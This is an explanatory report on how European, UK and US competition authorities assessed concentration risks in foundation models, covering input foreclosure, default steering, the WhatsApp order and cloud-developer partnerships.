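# Competition authorities' warnings about concentration in generative AI and foundation models

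## What the authorities said, and what force it has

Between 2023 and 2026, competition authorities in Europe, the United Kingdom and the United States warned that a few large technology companies could come to control generative AI, which produces text, images, sound and code. Their warnings centred on foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Examples include OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude.

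The "AI stack" is the set of supply layers behind such a model: chips, cloud computing (rented from a provider), data, the models and the applications that run on them. Oxera's *AI, competition, and regulation* (2025), a briefing paper from an economics consultancy, groups these layers into inputs, modelling and deployment, and notes that some companies work in several at once. Much of the authorities' concern comes from this overlap. A company that rents computing to a model developer and also sells a competing model may gain by treating that developer badly.

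### The authorities' tools

A competition authority is a public body that enforces laws against restricting competition. The European Commission does this for the European Union, alongside national bodies such as France's Autorité de la concurrence. The United Kingdom has the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The United States has two authorities, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Justice Department.

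Their oldest power is to act against a firm that has already misused its position, for instance by foreclosure, which means shutting rivals out by denying them an input or a route to customers, or by making either worse or more expensive. Such cases are slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search engine in 2020, and a court found in 2024 that Google had broken the law but issued its order only in September 2025. Gail Slater, then head of the Antitrust Division, described the order in a speech that month, *Assistant Attorney General Gail Slater Delivers Keynote*. The order requires Google to share search data with qualified competitors, including AI companies.

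Merger control lets an authority review a deal before it takes effect if the deal would give one firm control of another or influence over it. The authority can block the deal or attach conditions. It can also run a market study, in which it examines how a sector works without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The FTC can compel companies to hand over internal documents for these studies.

The EU and the UK have since given their authorities another kind of power. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act and the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act of 2024, the authorities designate certain very large platforms and impose rules on them in advance, without first having to prove an abuse. The US Congress has passed no similar law, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs noted in *EU, UK and US Competition Agencies Issue Joint Statement on AI Risks* (2024).

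### Concentration and market power

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms account for most of a market. Economists usually measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures concentration by adding the squares of firms' market shares. If four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the two smallest merge, the shares become 40, 30 and 30 and the index rises to 3,400. Ten equal firms would give 1,000, and a monopolist 10,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and a merger that adds more than 100 points to it is presumed harmful, though the companies may rebut the presumption.

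Outside merger review, a high concentration figure has no legal consequence by itself. European law forbids abusing a dominant position, and US law forbids winning or keeping a monopoly by exclusionary means. Neither forbids having most of a market, since a firm may have it because its product is better.

A high index also does not prove market power, which is a firm's ability to profitably raise prices or lower quality. The firm with 40 per cent has little power if its customers can switch the day after it raises its price. A firm with a modest share may have considerable power over customers whose data and software are tied to its service. The index also depends on how the analyst defines the market. A chipmaker may have a small share of all processors but an enormous share of chips for training large models.

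In August 2026, an interviewer asked FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson whether four or five major AI laboratories were enough for competition (Casper 2026, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*). Ferguson declined to give a number and pointed instead to the cost of building a competitive model, which appeared to be falling. That is a sensible answer, because low entry costs limit what even a handful of firms can do.

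### The documents in order

- September 2023: the CMA published its first report on foundation models.
- April 2024: the CMA followed with an update that set out six principles for the market.
- June 2024: the French authority issued an opinion on competition in generative AI.
- July 2024: the European Commission, the CMA and both US agencies issued a joint statement.
- October 2024: competition authorities of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, issued a communiqué.
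- January 2025: the FTC released a staff report on partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers.
- July 2026: the French authority issued a second opinion.

### The joint statement of 23 July 2024

Four officials signed the *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (2024): Margrethe Vestager, the European Commission's competition commissioner; Sarah Cardell, chief executive of the CMA; Jonathan Kanter, then head of the Antitrust Division; and Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC. It was the first time the four agencies had jointly stated their views on competition in AI.

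The authorities began with control of key inputs. Foundation models need specialised chips, large amounts of computing power and data, and scarce technical expertise. If a few companies control one of these inputs, they can exploit the bottleneck and influence which innovations go ahead. A chip supplier or cloud provider can do this by serving a rival later or on worse terms, without refusing it outright.

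Their next concern was the power that large digital firms had before generative AI arrived. Such a firm may already control the channels through which people will encounter AI. For example, the owner of a phone's operating system could make its own assistant the default, a practice known as self-preferencing. Vestager and colleagues added that feedback and network effects could raise the barriers to entry, because more users generate more data, which improves the product and draws more users. Generative AI could therefore strengthen large firms that it might otherwise have displaced.

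The signatories accepted that some partnerships, investments and other arrangements between firms do no harm, but wrote that major firms could use others to "undermine or coopt competitive threats". A young developer that depends on an incumbent for money and computing has less reason to compete with the incumbent's main business. This can be true even when the incumbent's stake is too small to count as control.

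The signatories set out three principles to address these risks. Fair dealing means that firms with market power refrain from exclusionary tactics. Interoperability means that AI products and their inputs work together, so customers can combine suppliers; the signatories said they would look closely at any claim that privacy or security prevents this. Choice means that businesses and consumers can pick among diverse products and are not locked in. The signatories also included under choice the scrutiny of deals that might sidestep merger review, and the position of writers, artists and publishers, who suffer if their work has only a few buyers.

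Two further warnings concern the use of AI rather than control over it. The first is that competitors might use algorithms to share sensitive information or fix prices, and that firms might use them to discriminate unfairly between customers. The second is that consumers might suffer when companies use their data deceptively to train models, or fail to tell them that a service relies on AI. These harms could arise even in a market with many AI suppliers, so they do not support the warning about concentration. The consumer pledge covers only the CMA and the two US agencies, which have consumer protection powers, and not the Commission.

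The statement has little legal force. It names no company and announces no case, as the law firm Mintz noted in *Top Competition Enforcers in the US, EU, and UK Release Joint Statement*. It contains no market shares, prices or other measurements, and the signatories described each risk as something that "could" or "may" happen. The principles are matters of degree (more interoperability will probably bring more innovation), so they don't define what would count as a violation. The signatories also wrote that their decisions would "always remain sovereign and independent", and the FTC stressed this in its own announcement. The CMA told journalists that signing did not affect its merger reviews of Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI and Inflection, or of Amazon's with Anthropic.

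The July 2024 joint statement is a declaration of intent. In it, four competition authorities told companies and their lawyers which conduct they would be looking at and that they would share what they learned. The statement is good evidence that the four agreed on the problems at the time, but it gives no evidence that they were right. Any such evidence has to come from the market studies.

### Whether to act early

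The sentence that drew the most attention was a commitment to deal with risks "before they become entrenched or irreversible harms". The reasoning draws on experience with search engines and social networks. Where users, data and quality reinforce one another, a market can tip, meaning that one firm gets so far ahead that rivals cannot catch up however much they spend. Fining that firm afterwards does not bring the rivals back. Squire Patton Boggs read the statement as a shift from punishing conduct after the fact to intervening before harm occurs. That reading somewhat overstates the text. The signatories promised to use their "available powers" promptly, and the two American agencies had none of the newer laws that set rules for firms in advance.

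Ferguson made the opposing case in January 2025, three days before he became chair of the FTC. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he argued that rushing to regulate could stifle a young technology or push its development to hostile countries. He also argued that AI might be the most serious challenge the large technology firms had faced since they became dominant, in which case a clumsy rule would protect the firms it was meant to restrain. He supported publishing the FTC's staff report but objected to its section on possible future effects. The study had taken under a year and covered three partnerships among five companies, which he thought was far too little to support forecasts about an industry.

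Slater also argued that rules imposed on a whole industry in advance narrow the directions in which anyone can innovate, and that large incumbents can afford to comply with them while start-ups cannot. She preferred antitrust cases, which target particular firms after illegal conduct. This slightly overstates the difference, since merger control is part of antitrust law and has always relied on predictions.

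Both sides can cite the Google case in their support. According to Slater, Google illegally monopolised search for more than a decade, and the joint statement's signatories wanted to avoid that kind of delay. But the court's order covered generative AI while that market was still forming, and the judge held that Google could not repeat its search tactics there. The timing was partly luck, because a suit against Google was already under way when chatbots appeared. If a new case had been filed on the day of the joint statement and took as long, the order would come in mid-2029.

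The disagreement is about which mistake is harder to undo. If an authority waits and the market tips, a court must try to recreate competitors that no longer exist. If it acts on a bad forecast, investments and products are lost that nobody can count, because they never appear. Oxera, which advises clients on some of these questions, took no side but asked whether the authorities were responding to concrete risks or overreacting to criticism that they had acted too late in other digital markets.

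Two years of evidence have helped the sceptics on one point, because the market for models had not tipped by August 2026. That month, according to Casper, Ferguson called competition among developers of large language models "pretty ferocious" and cited near-weekly releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Frequent releases are much weaker evidence of competition among the suppliers on which all these developers depend, and Ferguson himself saw the danger in chips, energy and construction. He feared that monopolists in those inputs could squeeze AI developers, or that a company could buy its way to a chokepoint. This is very close to the warning about inputs that Khan had signed.

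### The statement after its signatories

Three of the four signatories have left office. Vestager's term at the Commission ended in late 2024, and Teresa Ribera took over the competition portfolio. Kanter and Khan left around the change of US administration in January 2025. Parks (2026), in *Mamdani appoints former FTC chief Lina Khan to manage city's business growth*, reported Khan's appointment to a New York City post. Cardell was still chief executive when she wrote to Parliament in July 2026.

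Their successors do not appear to have withdrawn the statement. The FTC still had its announcement online in December 2025, and the CMA still had the text online in March 2026 and had not updated it since publication. But an old web page is weak evidence of commitment, and the new officials' own statements are more useful.

The Justice Department continued for a time to use the joint statement's analysis without attributing it. In a September 2025 speech, Slater called access to key inputs and distribution channels a legitimate subject for antitrust. She also repeated the joint statement's sentence on interoperability almost word for word, without citing it. In a footnote, she credited a speech by Vice President Vance for the related point that firms may use privacy as a pretext for refusing to interoperate. The administration fired Slater in February 2026 (Techdirt, *MAGA's Always Bogus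 "Antitrust Movement" Comes To A Screeching Halt*, 2026). Omeed Assefi was acting head that spring, and over the summer a more senior official, Stanley Woodward, took direct charge of the division (Law360, *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*). Adam Candeub, the president's nominee to head the division and a prominent critic of large technology companies, had a Senate hearing on 5 August (Mallon, *Trump's antitrust pointman could reshape Big Tech cases against Google and Apple*, 2026). After so many changes in leadership, it is hard to call the division's position settled.

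The FTC's position has been steadier. Ferguson wrote in 2025 that the agency must stop incumbents from controlling AI innovators to blunt a competitive threat. This restates the joint statement's concern about partnerships, but he has dropped the readiness to step in early. He has also narrowed the agency's consumer protection work. He says it now pursues false claims about AI products, and no longer pursues products merely because someone could use them illegally. In April 2026 he told lawmakers that the FTC should not be an overarching regulator of AI (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). But that September he questioned the sincerity of AI developers that asked for safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

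The signatories' promise to decide independently chiefly meant that no jurisdiction would decide for another, and that still holds. But a Supreme Court ruling has since made the FTC as answerable to the White House as the Justice Department is (Law360, *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*). A future president who wanted the agency to go easier or harder on AI companies would meet less resistance than in 2024.

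Cardell stayed at the CMA, but the agency's emphasis changed. The government wanted regulators to put growth first, and in January 2025 Doug Gurr, a former Amazon executive, replaced the CMA's chair after disputes over the agency's direction, according to Retail Systems' *Former Amazon executive named permanent chair of UK competition watchdog*. The CMA confirmed Gurr for a five-year term in February 2026. Around that time Cardell described the agency's aim as "not competition for its own sake, but in service of national priorities", as quoted in the law firm Macfarlanes' *Confirmation of CMA permanent chair highlights the political tightrope*. This doesn't contradict the joint statement, which also presented competition as a route to growth. But an authority that must show it is good for business confidence needs a stronger case to act against a harm that has not yet happened.

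## Control of computing, data and access to users

The joint statement listed risks without arguing for them at length, but the studies that the CMA and France's Autorité de la concurrence published between 2023 and 2026 give the arguments. One argument concerns the inputs developers need to build a model, and the other the products through which people use it.

### Withholding an input

The argument about inputs has four premises:

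1. A developer needs a great deal of computing, data and expertise to build a competitive foundation model.
2. A few firms control at least one of these inputs, and developers cannot easily get it elsewhere.
3. Some of those firms also sell AI, or have another business that AI might displace.
4. Such a firm would gain more than it lost by withholding the input, or by supplying it late or at a higher price.

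If all four conditions hold, foreclosure is likely, and customers end up with fewer and worse models. Much of the doubt is about whether withholding is profitable, because turning away a customer costs money.

An invented example shows what the answer depends on. A cloud provider earns a margin c of $20 million a year on the computing it sells to a rival developer, and the developer makes a profit m of $50 million a year. If the provider cuts the developer off and the developer closes, some of its customers will move to the provider's own model. Others will go to a third company or give up on AI. Let d be the share of the rival's profit that moves to the provider. Cutting the rival off pays only if

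d × m > c

If d is 30 per cent, the provider gains $15 million and loses $20 million by refusing to supply the rival, so it should keep supplying. If d is 60 per cent, it gains $30 million and refusing is profitable. The break-even point is 40 per cent, so refusing is profitable only if the provider's model is a fairly close substitute for the rival's.

The incentive is weaker when there are other suppliers, because the developer can switch instead of closing. If it moves to another cloud and loses only a quarter of its business, the provider gains $7.5 million even with d at 60 per cent, and still gives up the whole $20 million margin.

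A shortage of computing has the opposite effect. The provider can sell the freed capacity to another customer at much the same price, so c falls towards zero, and the developer struggles to find a replacement. The incentive to refuse also grows if the provider has another business to protect. If the rival's model would take $10 million a year from the provider's search engine, refusal is profitable even with d at 30 per cent, because the provider gains $25 million in total.

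The same calculation applies if the provider worsens its service instead of refusing to supply it. Suppose it slows the service until the developer loses a tenth of its customers and buys a tenth less computing. Both sides of the inequality shrink in the same proportion, so slowing the service is profitable whenever refusal would be. An authority would find the slowdown much harder to prove than a refusal.

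### The CMA's change of tone

The CMA's initial report of September 2023 considered how foundation models might affect competition and consumers, and proposed principles for the sector. In April 2024, Cardell told a conference in Washington that the agency had begun this work out of curiosity and now had "real concerns", according to the CMA's announcement.

The agency explained the change in an update paper, *AI Foundation Models* (2024). It argued that a few large technology firms might have both the ability and the incentive to shape the market in their own interests. Their ability came from strong positions in computing, data and expertise, or in the products through which people use AI. Their incentive came partly from fear that AI could disrupt markets in which they already had power, such as search.

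The evidence was mixed. Developers had released more than 120 models since the first report, bringing the known total to over 330. Google and Anthropic had new models that they said matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-4, and several companies had released or announced rivals to Nvidia's chips. But Nvidia's chips were still scarce, and only a handful of developers could rely on their own computing power. Rich firms also had an advantage in competing for staff. OpenAI had reportedly offered researchers at Google up to $10 million a year.

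This evidence supports the premises that inputs are scarce and that some firms supply them to their own competitors. It gives much weaker support to the premise that withholding them would be profitable. The CMA did not estimate what a provider would gain or lose by withholding computing, and its examples were of firms with strong positions rather than firms that had cut off a rival.

The agency set out six principles:

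- **Access:** developers can get data, computing and expertise without undue restriction.
- **Diversity:** the market sustains different kinds of model and different ways of selling them.
- **Choice:** customers can switch between models and are not locked into one provider.
- **Fair dealing:** firms do not use anti-competitive bundling, tying or self-preferencing.
- **Transparency:** customers know enough about the risks and benefits of AI products.
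- **Accountability:** each firm takes responsibility for what it controls.

The CMA urged firms to follow these principles but could not punish them for declining. It pointed to its existing enforcement powers and to those it expected under the new digital markets law.

It also pointed to a market investigation into cloud services already under way. The investigation's panel reported in July 2025 that competition in the UK cloud market was not working well, and recommended that the CMA consider designating Amazon and Microsoft under the new law. This supports the premise that a few firms control computing. But the panel studied cloud customers in general, so its findings are only indirect evidence about how a provider would treat a competing AI developer.

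### The French opinion of 2024

France's Autorité de la concurrence took evidence from about 40 parties and ten trade associations for Opinion 24-A-05, which it summarised in *Generative artificial intelligence*. It found five high barriers to entry: specialised chips, cloud services, data, skilled staff and money. Companies in the sector raised over $22 billion in 2023, up from about $4 billion in 2022.

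The large digital firms could overcome each of these barriers more easily than a newcomer. They bought chips in bulk from Nvidia and designed their own. Google's parent company owned YouTube, a source of training data, and Google had agreed to pay the discussion site Reddit $60 million a year for more. These firms also had millions of users, whose feedback could improve the next model.

Some of the risks the authority described were already visible. Developers depended on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, because nothing else was fully compatible with its chips. Cloud providers gave start-ups unusually large credits for free computing. These credits often benefit young companies, but technical obstacles made it hard for a developer that had built everything on one cloud to move to another. In the invented example, this difficulty made refusal unprofitable.

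The Autorité de la concurrence asked for no new legislation. It recommended that:

- the European Commission consider applying the Digital Markets Act to the cloud marketplaces through which businesses rent models;
- French consumer protection officials watch how providers use cloud credits;
- those enforcing the EU's AI Act make sure that it does not hold back smaller firms;
- competition authorities use all their existing tools quickly if harm appears.

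It also supported public supercomputers and wanted governments to open them to private companies under certain conditions. This proposal addresses foreclosure most directly because it would add a supplier of computing power. Its effect would depend on the machines' scale, since one that can fine-tune a model may be far too small to train a leading one.

### Open models and the cost of running them

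The most serious objection to the argument about inputs is that a newcomer can avoid most of the cost of training by adapting an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025), the Brussels think tank CERRE counted the growing importance of open models among the changes that made lasting and intense competition possible. It still saw some potential chokepoints, including access to a user's history with a service.

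The French authority gave the objection some support in its second opinion, *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026). It found that access to other companies' models, including open-weight ones, had lowered the barriers to offering AI products, and that the underlying model was sometimes no longer what set competitors apart. If a cloud provider drove a rival out of business, some of the rival's customers could therefore turn to products built on an open model. The better those products are, the lower d is and the less the provider gains from foreclosure.

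The Autorité de la concurrence noted in the same opinion that running a model can cost far more in total than training it. It cited research suggesting that multi-step tasks may use up to 1,000 times as many tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) as ordinary tasks. It also cited an estimate by the consultancy EY that a single response cost 4 cents in 2023, while an average multi-step task would cost $1.20 in 2026. Because these figures compare a single response with a multi-step task, they indicate that customers now ask for much more computing, not that each unit of it has become more expensive.

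Open models therefore weaken the argument about training more than the argument about computing. A start-up with a free model and ten million users still has a very large computing bill, and most such companies will pay it to a cloud provider.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek brought wide attention to the open-weight objection in January 2025 with a model that seemed to have cost far less to train than its American competitors. In a submission to the OECD (2025), the French authority maintained that its 2024 description of the companies in the sector was still valid. This only partly answers the objection, because the same companies can occupy the same layers while the barriers between them fall.

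### Steering users

The other argument does not depend on scarce inputs. It runs as follows:

1. Most people will come to AI through products they already use, such as a phone, a search engine or office software.
2. A few firms control those products.
3. These firms can favour their own AI by making it the default, bundling it with something else or keeping competitors out.
4. Enough users will accept what is in front of them, even when a rival is better.

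In 2024, the CMA gave early examples of firms adding AI models to their existing products. Microsoft was building its Copilot assistant into Office, Windows and the Bing search engine, and Google was adding its own model to search. The CMA accepted that this could benefit users, but worried that a firm might also use pre-installation or technical compatibility to disadvantage rival models, and then use the data from its extra users to increase its advantage.

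There is fairly wide agreement that AI products are becoming a main route to other services. Even the International Center for Law & Economics, a US research group usually sceptical of early intervention, told the French authority that people's online activity increasingly goes through assistants and agents. The harder question is whether the companies that control these products can use them to exclude competitors.

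The French opinion of July 2026 covers AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with some independence, though the authority's figures also include ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT. The opinion distinguishes between entering the market and growing in it. Entry is comparatively easy because a company can rent another firm's model or download an open one. Renting makes the company more dependent, since the model's owner can change the terms. Growing is hard because the company must find users, pay for every answer it gives them and compete with firms that have years of data.

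Established firms can spend less to reach users because they can add AI assistants to their existing products. Google can put its Gemini assistant on Android phones, Microsoft can put Copilot in Office and Meta can put Meta AI in WhatsApp. The Autorité de la concurrence acknowledged that OpenAI and Anthropic had won large positions without controlling the whole supply chain, but it thought that integration made growth expensive for other firms.

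### What the 84 per cent figure measures

According to the authority, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84 per cent of the worldwide sector in May 2026. The authority took this figure from a news site, which got it from Sensor Tower, a company that sells data on app use. Sensor Tower's measure of audience share counts unique users across mobile apps and the web (Sensor Tower, 2026), so someone who asks Claude one question a month counts as much as someone who works with it all day.

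By time spent in assistant apps in early 2026, the top three were instead ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini, which together accounted for nearly 90 per cent. Neither measure covers the software companies that pay to use a model in their own products, an important source of income for Anthropic.

The combined share also does not determine the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Three firms with equal shares totalling 84.4 per cent would contribute about 2,375 points, while one firm with 80 per cent and two with 2.2 per cent each would contribute about 6,410. Tech Digest's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% as AI competition intensifies* reports the actual split as 46.4 per cent for ChatGPT, 27.7 for Gemini and 10.3 for Claude, which contributes about 3,026 points. The remaining companies, each with less than 5 per cent, can add fewer than 80.

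This is well above the 1,800-point threshold in the US merger guidelines. But those guidelines assume a properly defined market, normally measured by something closer to sales. In its slides on *The competitive functioning of the generative AI sector* (2024), the French authority itself called the relevant markets difficult to define.

ChatGPT had more than half of all users in January 2026 but lost that majority by spring. Huang (2026), in *State of AI 2026*, a summary of Sensor Tower's findings, attributed Gemini's growth partly to its place on Android phones, which fits the authority's argument. But Claude's share in the United States rose from 4.4 per cent to nearly 14 per cent in the year to May, although it had no phone operating system or office suite behind it.

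Claude's rise is hard to generalise from because its cause was unusual. Many Americans deleted ChatGPT in March after OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department of War, and many of them seem to have switched to Claude. They were nonetheless able to switch quickly. Users have also become more willing to move between models, according to InternetUA's *Частка ChatGPT на ринку ШІ вперше опустилася нижче 50%* (2026), which drew on the same data. Defaults evidently help to retain users, but in 2026 they did so less effectively than the argument requires.

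Switching assistants could become harder as agents accumulate personal histories, such as a user's diary, purchases and writing style. In *AI agents*, its summary of the opinion, the Autorité de la concurrence therefore urged companies to let users take their data with them. It also asked for open technical standards and closer scrutiny of defaults, and repeated its proposal on cloud marketplaces. It again preferred to rely on existing law and, where something new was needed, to try non-binding guidance first.

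The authority also warned that the agents themselves could become gatekeepers. They supplied less than 5 per cent of online shops' traffic, but the authority thought this could reach 20 to 25 per cent by 2030. An agent that shows a shopper three offers strongly influences which shops survive. Such a gatekeeper might be OpenAI as easily as Google.

### The WhatsApp order

The European Commission has applied the argument about users to WhatsApp. Meta changed WhatsApp's terms for businesses so that other companies could no longer offer their AI assistants there, which left only Meta AI. The Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025, according to B.T.'s *EU-Kommissionen pålægger Meta at åbne for konkurrerende AI-assistenter* (2026). Meta then offered to readmit its rivals for a fee. The Commission was not satisfied and in April 2026 threatened to make Meta restore free access.

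On 9 June the European Commission ordered Meta to give rival AI chatbots free access to WhatsApp, with five working days to comply, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free*. The order is an interim measure, which the Commission can impose before it finishes an investigation if a breach looks likely and waiting could do serious and irreparable damage. Ribera said that Meta's fee was too high for competitors to sustain but gave no figures (Chan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026).

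Meta said it would appeal. It called the order regulatory overreach and complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get free use of a product that many European businesses pay for. The complaint has some merit, since Meta AI had under 5 per cent of assistant users worldwide, while OpenAI had nearly half. But the Commission's case rests on Meta's power in messaging, which a firm can misuse to catch up in AI as well as to stay ahead.

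The inequality from the cloud example helps explain the dispute. Under the old terms, rival assistants could send some messages free of charge, so Meta probably gave up little income (c) by excluding them. When c is that small, exclusion can be profitable even if few users move to Meta AI. A small c is also consistent with an innocent motive, since a company may stop offering a free service because it costs money to provide. Meta argued that technical pressures justified the ban. The Commission rejected this, along with the claims that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that the fee had restored meaningful access, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

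The Commission issued an order about six months after opening the case, whereas the American search case against Google took five years. The Commission was faster because it acted before proving a violation. The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first, and the investigation has no deadline.

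## Partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers

Microsoft, Amazon and Google all build their own AI models, but between 2019 and 2024 they also invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and Anthropic without taking over either company. The joint statement warned that such deals could neutralise future rivals.

### Influence without a takeover

A developer that depends on one investor for money and computing power is reluctant to challenge that investor. If the contract also bars the developer from using other suppliers, the developer cannot threaten to leave, and competing cloud providers lose a very large customer. Partners also share technical plans and sales figures, even when they sell rival models.

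A stake can also change how the investor treats other developers. In the earlier cloud example, the provider kept supplying a rival because refusing would gain it $15 million, or 30 per cent of the rival's $50 million profit, but lose it $20 million. If the provider's partner would win another 40 per cent, or $20 million, and the provider receives 30 per cent of its partner's profit, refusing would bring the provider a further $6 million and leave it $1 million better off.

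A cloud provider can offer a young developer money, cheap computing, engineers and business customers in a single deal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that he expected the cost to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. The CMA accepted that such partnerships might be essential to the success of independent developers.

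### What the FTC found

In January 2024, the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the basis for its market studies, to request the contracts, the reasons behind them, evidence of influence and senior managers' analyses of the effect on competition.

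The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) draws on information the companies supplied until September 2024 and public information up to January 2025. The commissioners voted 5-0 to release it. Staff left out many names and blacked out passages to protect trade secrets, so many findings refer to "at least one" partnership without identifying it.

All three cloud providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had significant equity or rights to profits, and a share of revenue. According to press reports, Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits was capped at $92 billion. Some of the companies had considered that a provider might eventually buy its partner outright, while others were less keen on the idea.

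Cloud providers' formal influence over AI developers varied. At least one provider could consult its partner's leadership, and at least one received advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person had earlier sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

Some contracts also restricted how developers sold their models. At least one partnership required the developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as those it sold through its own API, the interface through which businesses send requests to a model. The developer could not release a new model on its own API first, or attract customers there with a substantially better one. This condition protects the cloud provider's investment in distribution, but it also removes one way for the developer to become less dependent on that provider.

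Cloud providers and AI developers shared information with each other. Engineers from one partner could work inside the other, and one company called this "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. At least one cloud provider planned to train its own models on its partner's output. Another saw its partner's weekly revenue trends and customer updates. One provider described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure", which would help it decide what chips and data centres to build.

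In return, developers received discounted computing. Some discounts were much larger than those the providers advertised, but the FTC had not collected data on the discounts that other large customers negotiated privately. Its evidence therefore does not show that the partners paid less than a similar customer would have.

### Circular spending

Much of the money that the providers invested was due to come back to them, because the developers promised to spend it on cloud services. The FTC's staff called this "circular spending" and compiled the following figures from public reports:

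| Partnership | Investment | Developer's cloud commitment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Microsoft-OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon-Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google-Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The investments by Google, Amazon and Microsoft total $24.3 billion. Anthropic committed to spend at least $1.18 on Google's cloud for each dollar Google invested. It committed to spend at least 50 cents on Amazon's cloud for each dollar Amazon invested, but this excludes anything Anthropic promised in return for Amazon's second $4 billion. Counting only the first $4 billion, the commitment equals the investment. The ratio for Microsoft can't be calculated.

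Anthropic reportedly had five years to spend its first $4 billion with Amazon, an average of $800 million a year. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider spends 60 cents to supply a dollar's worth of computing. If it invests $4 billion in a developer that spends the same amount on its computing, the provider receives $4 billion in payment and spends $2.4 billion supplying the computing. The net cost of its $4 billion stake is therefore $2.4 billion.

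The arrangement also limits the provider's risk. One provider noted internally that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money. At least one provider had said publicly that separate teams handled its investment and its cloud contract, but the documents suggested that several companies saw the two as linked. One provider listed a large cloud commitment as its first reason for the partnership.

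The figures do not show how much the providers gained. The commitments are minimums, and a developer can meet them with money from customers or other investors. The providers' profit also depends on discounts and costs that the FTC did not publish. The figures also do not show how much computing the developers would have bought from the same provider anyway. A developer that needs $4 billion of computing may welcome an investor who pays for it, and any harm comes from being unable to buy the computing elsewhere.

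### Computing, switching and secrets

The FTC's staff named three areas to watch, starting with access to computing resources and skilled people. A cloud provider might favour its partner over other developers, and an exclusive contract might deprive competing providers of the customers they need to grow.

Internal documents confirmed that computing was scarce. One provider complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its AI chips, and that this was "driving hoarding behavior". In 2023, a provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing but could not sign long contracts. This is some of the best evidence in the study because it describes a shortage and the customers who could not get computing. But it does not show that providers were trying to weaken their partners' rivals, since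 a supplier with too few chips may prefer big, long-term customers even if it owns no part of them.

The evidence on talent was more limited. One company wrote that only a few groups in the world understood how to train a large language model. Staff asked whether partnerships might concentrate people with this expertise in a few firms, and pointed to deals in which Microsoft, Google and Amazon had hired the heads of AI start-ups.

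The second area was the difficulty of switching providers. Spending commitments and exclusivity clauses can make it hard for a developer to leave, and so can technology. Amazon rents out its AI chips only through its own cloud, and the chips need their own software. A developer that builds around them must change both chips and cloud if it leaves. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud and seems to have still been moving them 17 months later. The evidence for this is a note attached to a change in OpenAI's public code, so it is only a rough guide to how long a move takes.

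The third area was sensitive information. One provider acknowledged that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat" from it, and another document raised the risk of providers "cloning" their partners' research. The concern extends beyond the partnerships because each provider also runs a marketplace for many companies' models. At least one provider used its marketplace data to compare use of its own models with use of other companies' models and to make business decisions.

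Lina Khan described these risks more firmly than the staff had. In the FTC's announcement, she said the study shed light on how partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of key inputs, while the staff had written that they "could". The staff also warned that their work was not a formal legal or economic analysis and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law or how the partnerships affected competition.

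### The two commissioners' objection

Ferguson included these caveats in his case against the section on areas to watch, and fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak supported him. He told readers to skip the section or read it with "tremendous skepticism".

He was right that the study could not support a forecast. The staff had questioned only the partners. They had not taken evidence from developers that might have lost access to computing or from competing cloud providers, and they admitted that a finding about competition would need it.

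But skipping the section would mean missing the documents about hoarding and unserved start-ups, which are evidence about the past. Ferguson's objection applies much better to inferring a general effect on competition from those documents. It is also hard to study a partnership for possible harm without saying what the harm might be. Holyoak (2025) named a possible harm herself in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* when she suggested a future inquiry into whether contracts between such companies might restrict free speech.

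### The CMA's count and its legal test

In April 2024, the CMA reported more than 90 partnerships involving Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Apple or Nvidia. The total shows how common these deals had become, but it counts a small distribution agreement the same as Microsoft's investment in OpenAI.

The CMA therefore listed features that would make a partnership more worrying:

- one partner already has power over an input that developers need;
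- the models are highly capable or could become so;
- one partner has power in a market where companies will use the models;
- one partner gains influence over the other's models, especially if they exchange information and their incentives align.

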